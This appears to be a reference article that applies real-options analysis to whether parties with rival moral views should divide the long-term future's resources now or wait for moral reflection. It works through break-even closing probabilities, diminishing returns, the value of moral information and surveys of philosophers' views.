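# Real-options analysis of dividing future resources now or waiting

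## The choice between dividing the future now and waiting

Real-options analysis is a method from investment economics for timing decisions that are costly or impossible to reverse. Here the decision is whether people with rival values should agree now on how to share out the resources of the long-term future, or wait until they know more about ethics. Nobody today has a settled account of what makes a future good, which is a reason to wait, but advanced AI could give one party so much power that it no longer needs anyone's agreement.

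Suppose that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage from AI, a lead large enough to let one of them take control of almost all future resources. They could agree today, before either knows who will pull ahead, that each will get a fixed share regardless of the outcome. This example comes from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper on bargains that are possible only while the outcome is unknown. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI.

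A *division* is an agreement that gives each of several value systems a set share of future resources. Parties *commit* when they adopt a division now in a form that is hard or impossible to undo, and *defer* when they leave the choice open to decide later with more knowledge. The *window* is the period in which they can still agree on a division. The *fallback* is what happens if the window closes without one. In the case of the two powers, the fallback is that the winner controls nearly everything.

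### What rival values can gain from a division

Most of the resources to be divided are the matter and energy of other star systems and galaxies. Political control can also be divided. Groups could hold fixed voting weights in a common government or share command of the AI systems that keep order. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes two ways to divide space. Each faction could expand into its own region, or all factions could agree on one compromise design and send it everywhere, which would prevent any of them from cheating by settling more than a fair share.

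In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a case in which two groups with opposed values lose almost nothing by sharing resources. In their example, most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and would regard a flourishing civilisation across the Milky Way as about as good as the future could get. A minority are total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by the total wellbeing it contains, so they value each additional galaxy as much as the last. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach, each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standard. This works because the utilitarians give up only one galaxy among billions, while the majority has little use for the galaxies it gives up.

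The general idea comes from *Moral Trade* (2015), in which the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria, a vegetarian, cares most about animal suffering, and Paul cares about global poverty. Paul gives up meat on condition that Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and both think the world is better as a result. Both parties must prefer the deal to what Ord calls the default, the state of affairs without a trade. For Victoria and Paul, the default is to carry on as before, and either can return to it at any time by ending the arrangement. For the two powers, the default is a gamble on who wins, and they might be unable to undo a division of galaxies.

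The usual way to value a gamble is by its *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, in a race with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if that means losing most habitats. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning control of the future and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. But the welfarists could agree to remove only the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on, and to preserve some of everything for diversity. Tomasik supposes that this compromise would give both sides an outcome they rate at about 60 for certain.

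Compromise is valuable in this story because each side can satisfy its most important concerns first, so each additional unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Economists call this *diminishing returns*. This reference's running example, which is its own illustration and not a forecast, assumes diminishing returns. It has two moral views, and the outcome is worth 100 times the square root of the share of resources that goes to the correct one. If the correct view gets a quarter of all resources, the outcome is worth 50, half of the possible value. The other three quarters would add only another 50.

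Not every value system favors a guaranteed share. If returns are linear, half of the resources for certain is worth as much as an even chance of all of them, so a guarantee has no value as insurance. Tomasik also considers an agent with increasing returns, who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter is worth only a quarter of the maximum, while an even chance of all matter is worth half the maximum, so the agent will prefer to fight. Tomasik suspects that such agents are rare.

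Linear values may be common in a very rich world. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that once people have satisfied the wants that are easily sated, they will spend the rest on whatever they value with the slowest diminishing returns, whether that is the general good or more shrines to themselves. Two linear views that each want something highly specific have little to offer one another, unless some "hybrid good" serves both, such as a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. The gains from trade also depend on timing, because people who bargain before they are rich may be content with the goods that sate them quickly, but once they own those goods, they could want every further galaxy as much as the last. The rules matter too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns that a party can extort concessions by threatening to create things that another abhors.

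### Uncertainty about what is right

The ecologists and the welfarists know what they want, but the parties to a division can be just as subject to *moral uncertainty*, or doubt about which values are correct, as an impartial onlooker. Philosophers express this doubt in *credences*, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. In the running example, each of the two moral views has a credence of one half. If all the resources go to one view, the outcome is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, so its expected value is 50.

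A party with no moral doubts but only an even chance of winning faces the same calculation. Both this party and one with moral doubts can therefore want a division as insurance, but only the doubter has a moral reason to postpone it. *Moral information* is evidence or argument that changes how likely one thinks a moral view is to be right, and a person who is already certain expects none. The value of waiting for ethical knowledge depends entirely on people who admit they might be mistaken and would act differently if they found out they were.

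### Options on factories and on galaxies

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price up to a certain date. The holder uses it if prices move the right way and otherwise lets it lapse. Economists call an option *real* when it concerns a concrete undertaking, such as a mine or a power station, rather than a security. Often no contract is involved, and a firm holds the option simply because it can act later.

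A hypothetical firm can build a factory on its site for $100 million. In a year it will learn whether demand is strong, which would make the factory worth $180 million, or weak, which would make it worth $60 million. The two outcomes are equally likely. The factory is worth $120 million on average, so building today brings an expected profit of $20 million, and a manager who asked only whether the project makes money would go ahead. If the firm waits, however, it can build only if demand is strong. It then earns $80 million half of the time and nothing the other half, for an expected profit of $40 million (leaving aside interest and the lost year of sales). The additional $20 million comes from being free not to build if demand is weak. That freedom matters because the firm could not recover the cost of an unwanted factory.

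If a rival also bids for the site and the firm has an even chance of losing it during the year, waiting is worth only half of $40 million, which is no more than the firm can expect by building today. At any higher risk, it should build at once. Tomasik makes a similar comparison for founders deciding whether to sell their company or hold out for more. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued it at less than that.

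Committing to a division corresponds to building the factory, moral reflection corresponds to the year's news about demand, and a takeover by one party corresponds to losing the site. The comparison is inexact in one respect, because a firm can exercise its option alone but a division needs every party's consent. A party that has pulled far ahead may no longer see any reason to consent.

### How a choice could become permanent

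A treaty about galaxies would have to last far longer than any treaty has so far. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals without error, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

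They define *lock-in* as happening to a feature of the world at a certain time if its long-run form is notably uncertain before then and significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. They also define a narrower notion, *global value lock-in*. Before it happens, powerful actors might come to adopt many different values, but afterwards all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and none of them is at all likely to adopt any from outside it.

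In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill calls this the best available definition of lock-in and sketches how an agreement could meet it. The parties would train an AGI to understand the terms and aim to enforce them, and would give it the power to do so. They would store copies of it in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the systems in service have not drifted from it. Two countries would also need a way to verify that all military and police AI on both sides obeys the treaty. Nobody can do this today, so irreversible commitments are something that parties may become able to make in the future.

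By this definition, a takeover by a single power and a binding division are both lock-in events. Refusing to commit keeps options open only as long as nobody else causes lock-in. A division can rule out less than a takeover, because it fixes the shares but lets the holders change their minds about how to use them, unless the agreement also ties them to their present values. Irreversibility also comes in degrees, since there is no sharp line at which uncertainty has shrunk enough to count as lock-in.

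### Two pieces of advice that conflict

In 2018, MacAskill introduced the *long reflection*, the idea that humanity, once reasonably safe from catastrophe, should take the time to work out what is worth doing before it does anything momentous and irreversible. Ord gave the idea a prominent place in *The Precipice* (2020). Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that MacAskill spoke of perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another occasion of a million years. Forethought has since proposed a related aim called *viatopia*, a "waystation rather than a final destination", from which people could still reach a near-best future without yet knowing what it would look like.

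Estimates of how long reflection would take have shrunk since 2018. If AI can do a century of thinking in a few years, reflection might be over soon, and Torges has the impression that people in the field now take weeks or months seriously. Torges thinks this reasoning conflates learning, in the sense of arriving at more accurate beliefs, with changing what one values. AI can greatly speed up the first but not the second. Being told that after long thought you would come to prize a certain crystalline structure above all else would not make you prize it now. You would have to go through the change yourself, which takes time on the scale of a human life. The objection is strongest if ethics is partly a matter of choice. Torges accepts that if there are moral facts, AI could meaningfully speed up their discovery, although people would still have to want to act on them.

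The contrary advice is to make a deal while the parties still need to bargain. Tomasik wrote in 2013 that the easiest time to divide the reachable universe is before anyone sends out the first self-replicating probes. After that, a faction with a head start has less to gain from a deal. It might also try to keep its lead, for instance by capturing scarce assets that rivals need to build a space industry, as Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse describe in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026). Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues for early agreements but acknowledges that people may bind themselves before they are wise enough, and proposes capping the fraction of future resources that anyone can stake.

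### Learning, irreversibility and closure

Which of the two pieces of advice is right depends on three quantities, just as a firm should build in some circumstances and wait in others.

The gain from learning is how much reflection would improve the eventual choice. It is large if people are now very unsure, if reflection is likely to settle the matter, and if those who hold power then act on the result. If any of these conditions fails completely, the gain is zero, even if reflection leads to profound moral discoveries.

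Irreversibility causes a loss when the parties learn that a division was a mistake and cannot change it. This loss is the part of the gain from learning that they forfeit by committing to a division, so counting it as a separate item would count it twice. It ranges from zero, if they can freely revise the division as they learn, to the whole gain, if they can never revise it.

The risk of closure works in the opposite direction. The *hazard rate*, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that the window closes, given that it is still open. The *closing probability*, written h, is the chance that it closes before reflection is finished, so it depends on both the hazard rate and the length of the reflection. How soon the window may close is hard to estimate. For illustration, at a constant hazard rate of 5 percent a year, the closing probability is about 5 percent for a reflection that takes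 one year, 40 percent for one that takes ten, and 92 percent for one that takes fifty, which is closer to the human pace that Torges expects.

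## The basic calculation

In the factory example, the firm should build at once if the risk of losing the site is above 50 percent. The same arithmetic gives a break-even risk for dividing future resources. It uses three expected values: D for dividing now, W for deciding later with the window still open, and L for the fallback.

Committing yields D whatever happens to the window afterwards, because the parties already have their agreement. Deferring is a gamble. With probability h the window closes too soon and the outcome is worth L, and with probability 1 − h it stays open and the outcome is worth W. The parties should therefore commit when

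D ≥ (1 − h)W + hL.

The right-hand side equals W − h(W − L), so the condition becomes h(W − L) ≥ W − D. Dividing by W − L, which is positive as long as an informed choice is better than the fallback, gives the break-even rule: commit when

h ≥ h*, where h* = (W − D)/(W − L).

The numerator is what the parties give up by choosing before they know more. The denominator is what parties who wait lose if closure occurs. For the factory, in millions of dollars, D is 20, W is 40 and L is 0, so h* is 20/40.

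On a number line, h* is the fraction of the distance from L to W that lies between D and W. Even a small risk of closure justifies committing when D is close to W, because learning then adds little. If D is close to L, the division is hardly better than the fallback, and only near-certain closure justifies committing. More productive reflection raises W and therefore h*, while a better division or a worse fallback lowers h*. If L is above D, h* exceeds 100 percent, and no risk of closure, however high, justifies committing.

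Multiplying D, W and L by the same factor leaves h* unchanged, so the size of the reachable universe is not in itself a reason to divide resources now or to wait.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study this trade-off in a general form, for decision-makers whose forecasts improve while some of their options expire. They compare acting now, choosing now but acting later, and waiting for new information before choosing and acting. The *information gain* is the difference between the last two plans, since both involve the same delay and only the knowledge differs. The loss from delay is the difference between the first two, where only the timing changes. Waiting is safe if the gain is at least as large as the loss.

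In one simulation, a buyer can order from a flexible supplier before or after an updated forecast of demand. If late orders cost no extra, the buyer loses nothing by waiting. Once the surcharge on late orders passes about 0.54 per unit, ordering early is best in some situations.

For a division, the information gain from waiting is (1 − h)(W − D), because knowledge helps only if the window is still open. The loss from delay is h(D − L), because the parties miss the division only if the window has closed. Setting the two equal gives h* again. The urgency of a division therefore comes entirely from D − L, its advantage over the fallback.

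### The running example

In the running example, the outcome is worth 100 times the square root of the correct view's share. An even split gives the correct view half of all resources, whichever view that is, so D = 100 × √0.5, or 70.7. In the fallback, a coin flip decides which view takes everything, so L = 50. If reflection is certain to identify the correct view, and the parties then give it everything, W = 100. The break-even closing probability is

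h* = (100 − 70.7)/(100 − 50) = 0.586, or about 59 percent.

Over a ten-year reflection period, that corresponds to a hazard rate of 8 to 9 percent a year. At 5 percent a year, the window has a 40 percent chance of closing within the decade, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. That is more than 70.7, so the parties should wait.

Certainty that ten years of thought will settle ethics is a very generous assumption. Suppose instead that reflection has a 20 percent chance of settling the question and otherwise leaves everyone exactly as unsure as before, in which case the parties divide evenly after all. (Evidence that shifts credences without settling anything is also worth something, but takes more work to value.) Then W = 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70.7 = 76.6, and

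h* = (76.6 − 70.7)/(76.6 − 50) = 0.22, or about 22 percent.

That is only about 2.5 percent a year over ten years. At 5 percent a year, deferring is worth 65.9, so the parties should commit. Waiting would be worthwhile at that hazard rate only if reflection had at least a 47 percent chance of success. Two people who agree about the pace of AI can therefore disagree about whether to sign because one of them thinks moral philosophy is more likely to succeed.

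### Why diminishing returns matter

Now let the outcome be worth 100 times the correct view's share, without the square root. Half of the resources is worth 50, so D = 50. The coin flip is still worth 50 and full knowledge is still worth 100, so

h* = (100 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 1, or 100 percent.

Waiting is better than committing unless closure is certain, in which case the parties are indifferent. If reflection has only a 20 percent chance of producing an answer, W falls to 60, but h* is still 10/10. Because D equals L, the parties lose nothing in expectation by missing the chance to divide, so any chance of learning something is enough reason to wait.

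With diminishing returns, D is larger than L even though the correct view's expected share is one half in both cases. Forethought's paper on early agreements illustrates this effect with two parties who face two equally likely states. In one state, the first party has 100 units of resources and the second has 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. Each party values its holdings at their square root. Without a deal, each has an even chance of 10 or 5, which averages 7.5. If they agree to split the 125 units equally, each is sure of √62.5, or about 7.91. This follows from *Jensen's inequality*, by which a guaranteed average is worth more than a gamble with the same average when each additional unit is worth less than the last.

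The size of the gap depends on how quickly returns diminish. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists value a compromise at about 60 and the race at 50. If an informed choice would be worth 100, h* is (100 − 60)/(100 − 50), or 80 percent. In the running example, an onlooker who gives equal credence to value following the square root and value being linear gets D = 60.4 and an h* of about 79 percent.

Philosophers have found the same pattern in individual choices. A common proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, the average strength of the moral reasons for an action across theories, weighted by one's credence in each theory. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd considers a case with credences of 51 and 49 percent in two theories. Each theory assigns 10 to the action it ranks highest, −10 to the action the other theory ranks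 highest, and 9 to a compromise. The expected scores are 0.2 for the first theory's top action, −0.2 for the second's, and 9 for the compromise, so maximising expected choiceworthiness strongly favours hedging.

Lloyd's other case is linear. A banker who plans to give away most of her earnings has 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 percent in one that favours future generations. Under each theory, a dollar does five times as much good when it goes to the favoured cause. Giving everything to global health scores 340, a 60–40 split scores 308, and giving everything to future generations scores 260. Splitting is never best, though at equal credences every split would score the same, as in the linear version of the running example.

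This fits the argument in Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, that linear views have little to gain from trading with one another. They can have even less to gain when they are similar. For example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but of different deities, and nothing they could build would serve both. Either of them would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

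If trade adds so little, a linear view's prospects depend mainly on how much its holders control beforehand. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the general population. But a larger starting share is not a reason to divide early. If a view's holders would get a tenth of resources in a division and have a one-in-ten chance of winning everything without one, D and L are both 10, and h* is still 100 percent.

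### Better and worse fallbacks

Setting L at 50 assumes that the winner will act on one of the two views and has an even chance of picking the right one. A real winner might care about neither. Forethought warns that a single autocrat could enforce parochial values on everyone and that no one could leave. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct view. L is 25 if the winner has a one-in-four chance of acting on the correct view, and 0 if the winner is certain to ignore it. The table gives h* for these fallbacks under both assumptions about returns and both about reflection.

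| Returns to resources | L | h* if reflection is certain to settle the question | h* if it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (square root) | 50 | 59% | 22% |
| Diminishing (square root) | 25 | 39% | 11% |
| Diminishing (square root) | 0 | 29% | 8% |
| Linear | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Linear | 25 | 67% | 29% |
| Linear | 0 | 50% | 17% |

In the linear rows, D is higher than L when the fallback is bad enough, so the case for committing early does not depend entirely on diminishing returns. People with linear values would not mind the variance itself, but they could have reason to commit early as insurance against a winner who wastes the resources.

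The fallback might also be better than a coin flip. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* believed that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and achieving it. Let r be the chance that the winner does this, and suppose that otherwise the winner acts on one of the two views at random. Then L = 50 + 50r. If r is above about 41 percent, L is above 70.7, and dividing now is worse than letting someone win.

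Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this optimism. They observe that people today rarely act as if they were profoundly ignorant about morality. People want more of the things they like, including power, and superintelligent advice alone would not change that. This seems right, but it counts against W as well as L, since parties who share power may be no more willing to act on the conclusions they reach through reflection.

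### When answers and closure can come at any time

So far the parties have reflected for a fixed period and then decided. In reality, a decisive argument or a takeover could come in any year. Suppose answers arrive at a constant rate μ and the window closes, independently, at a constant hazard rate λ. The parties wait for whichever comes first.

Economists often model information in this way. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) concerns a buyer who has chosen a product of uncertain quality and can still pay a fee to exchange it. News about the product arrives in sudden jumps at random times (a *Poisson process*) in one version of the model, and as a continuous noisy signal in another. The rule below uses jumps because they suit a question that stays open until someone settles it.

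Over a very short time dt, parties who wait have a chance μ·dt of getting an answer, which improves their position by W − D. They also have a chance λ·dt of losing the window, which costs them D − L. Here W means the value once the question is settled, so it is 100 in the running example. There is no need to average in the cases where reflection fails, since the parties simply keep waiting. Committing is at least as good when λ(D − L) ≥ μ(W − D), or

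λ/μ ≥ (W − D)/(D − L).

The fixed-period rule gives the same inequality when h is replaced by λ/(λ + μ), the chance that closure comes before an answer. In the running example, the threshold is 29.3/20.7, which is exactly √2 before rounding, or about 1.41. In the linear version, D − L is zero, so no ratio is high enough.

The average wait for an event is one divided by its rate. The parties should therefore commit if they expect the window to last less than about 71 percent as long as reflection. If reflection takes ten years on average, the break-even life of the window is about seven years, or a hazard rate of 14 percent a year. If reflection takes fifty years, as it might at the human pace that Torges expects, the break-even life is about 35 years. If AI cuts reflection to one year, the break-even life is about eight and a half months.

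The break-even hazard rate of 14 percent a year is well above the 8 to 9 percent for a fixed ten-year reflection, because the parties can use an early answer before the window closes. The possibility of an early answer also raises the break-even rate when reflection is unpromising. A 20 percent chance of success per decade is an arrival rate of about 2.2 percent a year, which gives a break-even rate of about 3.2 percent, compared with 2.5 percent when the parties must wait the full ten years.

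The case for waiting is stronger when there are more than two views. If n views are equally likely to be correct, and equally likely to win if there is no division, then an equal division is worth 100/√n, the fallback is worth 100/n, and the threshold for λ/μ is √n. With a hundred views, dividing now is better than waiting only if the window is closing more than ten times as fast as answers arrive. An equal division is still worth ten times as much as the fallback, but it gives the correct view only 1 percent of resources, so there is much to gain from finding out which view is correct.

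Whether to divide resources now or wait depends only on the ratio of two rates, the speed of moral progress and the speed of the race for power. Forethought thinks that an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, might settle long-running moral questions within a few years. One power might also pull decisively ahead in the same period. If AI multiplied both rates by ten, the right decision would not change. Faster moral progress favours waiting only if it speeds up by a larger factor than the race for power does.

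### What the calculation assumes

The rule assumes one decision-maker who is unsure which view is correct and can speak for everyone. A party with no moral doubts would calculate differently. If it expects its rival never to change its mind, the best it can hope for from waiting is the same even split later, so W equals D, h* is zero, and it should sign at once. But if it is sure that honest reflection will persuade its rival, it sets W at 100 and will tolerate a 59 percent chance of closure. Both parties could be equally sure of persuading the other, in which case at least one would be wrong.

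Even the doubtful onlooker's W = 100 assumes that those who turn out to be mistaken will hand over their resources. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) points out that nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection, and that people might be much more willing to accept the results of a widely endorsed process now than once they know where it leads. He also suggests that people who doubt that there are moral facts can understand "the correct view" as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. But on that reading each party may have a different correct view, so there may be no single W for them all to maximise.

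The calculation also puts both views on one scale. Lloyd calls two theories *unit-comparable* if it makes sense to state the ratio between a difference in value on one and a difference in value on the other. The running example assumes this by setting each view's best outcome at 100 and its worst at zero. MacAskill asks whether the vast ideal future of an unbounded view, on which value can grow without limit, should count for much more than the modest ideal of a bounded one. If one view's best future counted for ten times as much as the other's, the best division now would give that view about 99 percent of resources, and h* would fall from 59 to about 17 percent. That division would already secure most of the value at stake, so learning more would add much less.

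Some philosophers would avoid the common scale. Lloyd thinks the banker should split her money 60–40, in line with her credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation, with more influence for the more credible ones. They leave open whether this is better than a version of expected choiceworthiness that derives the scale from each theory's own structure. For linear views, though, the bargaining approach does not make division more urgent. When the alternative to agreement is a lottery weighted by credence, it permits both the banker's 60–40 split and a 60–40 lottery for the whole sum, without favoring either.

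The calculation also requires probabilities, although for a fixed period of reflection a best guess is enough, because the value of deferring depends only on the average of h. Averaging the hazard rate λ instead is a mistake. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent a year. The chance that the window closes within ten years is then either 10 percent or 89 percent. The average of these, 49 percent, favours waiting in the running example. Using the average hazard rate, 10.5 percent a year, would give a closing probability of 67 percent, which would favour dividing now.

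The calculation assumes that a division covers either everything or nothing and that the parties keep to it. If they might break it, D is less than 70.7 and h* is higher. The calculation also assumes that the only downside of delay is the risk of closure, which is reasonable for resources that will last billions of years but not for parties who want their share soon.

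## What moral reflection is worth

Applying the break-even rule requires a value for W, the expected value of deciding later. The analysis so far has assumed that reflection either settles the moral question or changes nobody's mind, but most arguments shift people's confidence without settling the question. A person who gave two moral views equal credence might read a good book on ethics and become 60 percent confident in one of them. Parties who might lose the chance to agree on a division while they gather such evidence need to know what it is worth.

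### Information that could change a decision

In decision analysis, the *value of information* is the expected value of the choice one would make with the information, minus the expected value of the choice one would make without it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Jonny, who has fifty ice-cream cones to sell at a profit of $1 each and can reserve a stall on the beach for $10. He will sell every cone if it is sunny and none if it rains. Sun and rain are equally likely. Without a forecast, he reserves the stall and expects to make $15. With a perfect forecast, he reserves it only for a sunny day and expects to make $20, so the forecast is worth $5.

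The whole $5 comes from the rainy days. On a sunny day, the forecast doesn't change what Jonny does. If he could sell forty cones even in the rain, he would reserve the stall whatever the forecast, so he would have no reason to buy the forecast. The same is true if he is too lazy to reserve the stall in any weather.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free information cannot lower the expected value of a choice. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less can be just as correct relative to the evidence it uses. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) sets out the proof and finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in a note he never published.

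Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts and can first run a free experiment. For each act j and each possible result k, let f(j, k) be the probability of the result multiplied by the expected value of the act given that result. An agent who skips the experiment has to choose one act for all results, so the best she can expect is

max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)].

An agent who runs the experiment can choose the best act for each result, and expects

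sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)].

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because she could ignore the result and choose the same act either way. The two are equal only if one act is best whatever the result. In the running example, suppose the parties can give everything to one view, give everything to the other, or divide evenly, and can consult evidence that favours the correct view 80 percent of the time. Without the evidence they divide evenly, which is worth 70.7, but with it they give everything to the view it favours, which is worth 80.

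The proof of Good's theorem assumes that the information is free and that the agent always chooses the act with the highest expected value. She must also revise her credences by *conditionalisation*, so that her new credence in each hypothesis equals her earlier credence in it conditional on what she has learned. Gathering the information must not affect how well any of the acts turns out. Waiting to reflect on a division violates this last condition, because the window can close in the meantime. The theorem therefore guarantees that W is at least as high as D, but not that deferring is better than committing.

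Conditionalisation requires learning a proposition for certain, which moral arguments rarely allow. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* removes this difficulty by extending Good's result to agents who learn from uncertain evidence. Vague credences are a more serious problem. Many people could not say whether their credence in a moral theory is 30 or 50 percent, and *Can free evidence be bad?* proves that, under plausible decision rules for such imprecise beliefs, free evidence is not always worth having.

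### A price for moral information

MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral information has the same kind of value. In one of their cases, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. The Against Malaria Foundation can provide one extra year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. For the same $100, campaigns against battery cages can ensure that 3,800 hens live outside cages for about a year each. The foundation head is 99 percent sure that this has no moral value, but sees a 1 percent chance that the improvement for each hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaigns are worth 38,000 human years in expectation, so she should fund the malaria charity.

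If she could find out for certain, she would have a 1 percent chance of learning that the campaigns do as much good as 3.8 million human years, 3.7 million more than the malaria grant. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years in expectation. At $100 per year, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer on top of her $10 million. If the money had to come out of the $10 million instead, she should be willing to spend up to 27 percent of it.

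She cannot be certain whether hens matter, but she can read the philosophical literature. If the majority opinion there is right 90 percent of the time and holds that hens matter, her credence that they do should rise from 1 to 8.3 percent, which is enough to redirect the grant. At that reliability, the reading is worth 18.5 percent of her budget. At 75 percent reliability it is worth 2.9 percent. At 70 percent it is worth nothing, because even a majority in favour of the hens would raise her credence only to 2.3 percent, and she needs about 2.6 percent before the campaigns look better than the malaria charity.

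More often, getting moral information takes time. Another of the book's characters, Sophie, must choose between a career that helps her family and one that saves lives abroad. By the same method, she should be willing to spend sixteen of her forty working years studying ethics if that would tell her for certain how to weigh the two. MacAskill and colleagues do not recommend studying for that long, because she might learn most of what she needs in a few years, and people who study for too long can lose career options.

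They also observe that information is worth more when more is at stake, though for a division higher stakes leave h* unchanged.

### Imperfect evidence in the running example

Suppose that reflection leaves the parties with credence q in whichever view it favours. If they give that view a share s of all resources, the expected value is 100 × [q√s + (1 − q)√(1 − s)]. This is highest when the views receive resources in proportion to the squares of their credences, which gives

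W = 100 × √(q² + (1 − q)²).

At q = 80 percent, the squares are 0.64 and 0.04, so the favoured view gets 94 percent of resources and W is 82.5. The break-even closing probability is (82.5 − 70.7)/(82.5 − 50), or about 36 percent. The table gives the results for other values of q. Its last column, which corresponds to the foundation's 27 percent, shows the largest share of all resources that the parties should give up for the evidence if the window were sure to stay open.

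| Credence after reflection (q) | Best share for the favoured view | W | h* | Share of resources worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 72.1 | 6% | 4% |
| 70% | 84% | 76.2 | 21% | 14% |
| 80% | 94% | 82.5 | 36% | 26% |
| 90% | 99% | 90.6 | 49% | 39% |
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 59% | 50% |

Weak evidence justifies very little risk. If it left the parties 60 percent confident, they would move from an even split to 69–31, but the change would gain only 1.4 because they would already consider the even split nearly ideal. For modest shifts in credence, the gain grows roughly with the square of the shift, so a 20-point shift is worth about four times as much as a 10-point shift.

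A small chance of certainty can therefore be worth more than a guaranteed small gain in confidence. If weak evidence moved everyone to 60 percent confidence in one view, parties who had to bet on one view would pick the correct one 60 percent of the time. The same is true in the earlier case, where reflection has a 20 percent chance of settling the question and otherwise changes nothing. But W is 72.1 with the weak evidence and 76.6 in the earlier case, and h* is 6 percent and 22 percent respectively. Under linear returns, W is 60 in both cases. If the fallback is worth 25, h* is then 29 percent in both, while under diminishing returns the weak evidence would justify a risk of only 3 percent.

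At a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, it is worth waiting up to nine years for evidence that moves the parties to 80 percent, but only up to about sixteen months for evidence that moves them to 60 percent.

### How far philosophers change their minds

MacAskill and colleagues suggest using past experience to estimate what further reflection would achieve. Someone who has already studied ethics can count how often they changed their mind and estimate how much their decisions improved as a result. A beginner can use other people's experience.

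PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed philosophers in 2009 and 2020. Of all 3,226 people who took the first survey, about 52 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, and 31 percent favoured anti-realism (Econlib, 2009). In 2020, 62 percent of a group of 1,785 philosophers favoured realism and 26 percent anti-realism. The two groups differ too much for this to count as a trend.

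The philosophers who answered both surveys are a better guide to how much people change their views. Among them, most positions gained or lost less than 2 percentage points relative to their rivals in eleven years. Some positions in ethics moved further, with virtue ethics (which puts good character at the centre of morality) gaining 4.4 points and consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes) losing 4.0. The profession is also still far from agreement. In 2020, 37 percent favoured virtue ethics, 32 percent deontology (which puts duties first) and 31 percent consequentialism, with some choosing more than one.

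If ten years of reflection moved the parties in the running example by only four points, from 50 to 54 percent, h* would be about 1 percent. But the survey figures are net changes, in which shifts in opposite directions cancel out, so individual philosophers may have learned much more than the totals suggest.

The philosophers may also have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to evidence. The 2020 survey asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five people. Among those who took a side, 78 or 89 percent would divert the trolley, depending on which question came first. That 11-point gap is about twice the largest change in any answer over eleven years among the philosophers who took both surveys.

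These philosophers had already thought about ethics for years, and people who are new to the subject may have much more to learn. MacAskill and colleagues say that philosophical arguments have convinced many people that giving away much of their income is a duty rather than optional, and believe that philosophers are much more likely than the public to think it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggested to them that large changes of mind might be a sign of overconfidence. They accept that people often overreact to new moral arguments, but reply that overconfidence also stops people from changing their minds when they should.

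There may also be room for progress because so few people work on these questions. They estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05 percent of its income on directly asking what we ought to do, and they think even this small effort has produced significant progress over the past few centuries. Most philosophers in the 2020 survey also believed their subject makes progress, though slightly more chose "a little" than "a lot".

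### Whether reflection brings people together

Two parties who both reflect well can still reach different conclusions. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought argues that present agreement on goods such as health and wealth is a poor guide to what people will want later, because these goods help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, people who want to maximise pleasure and people who want to maximise satisfied preferences will try to create very different lives. Moral reflection has also barely begun, so small differences in people's views could grow, just as two walkers heading in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

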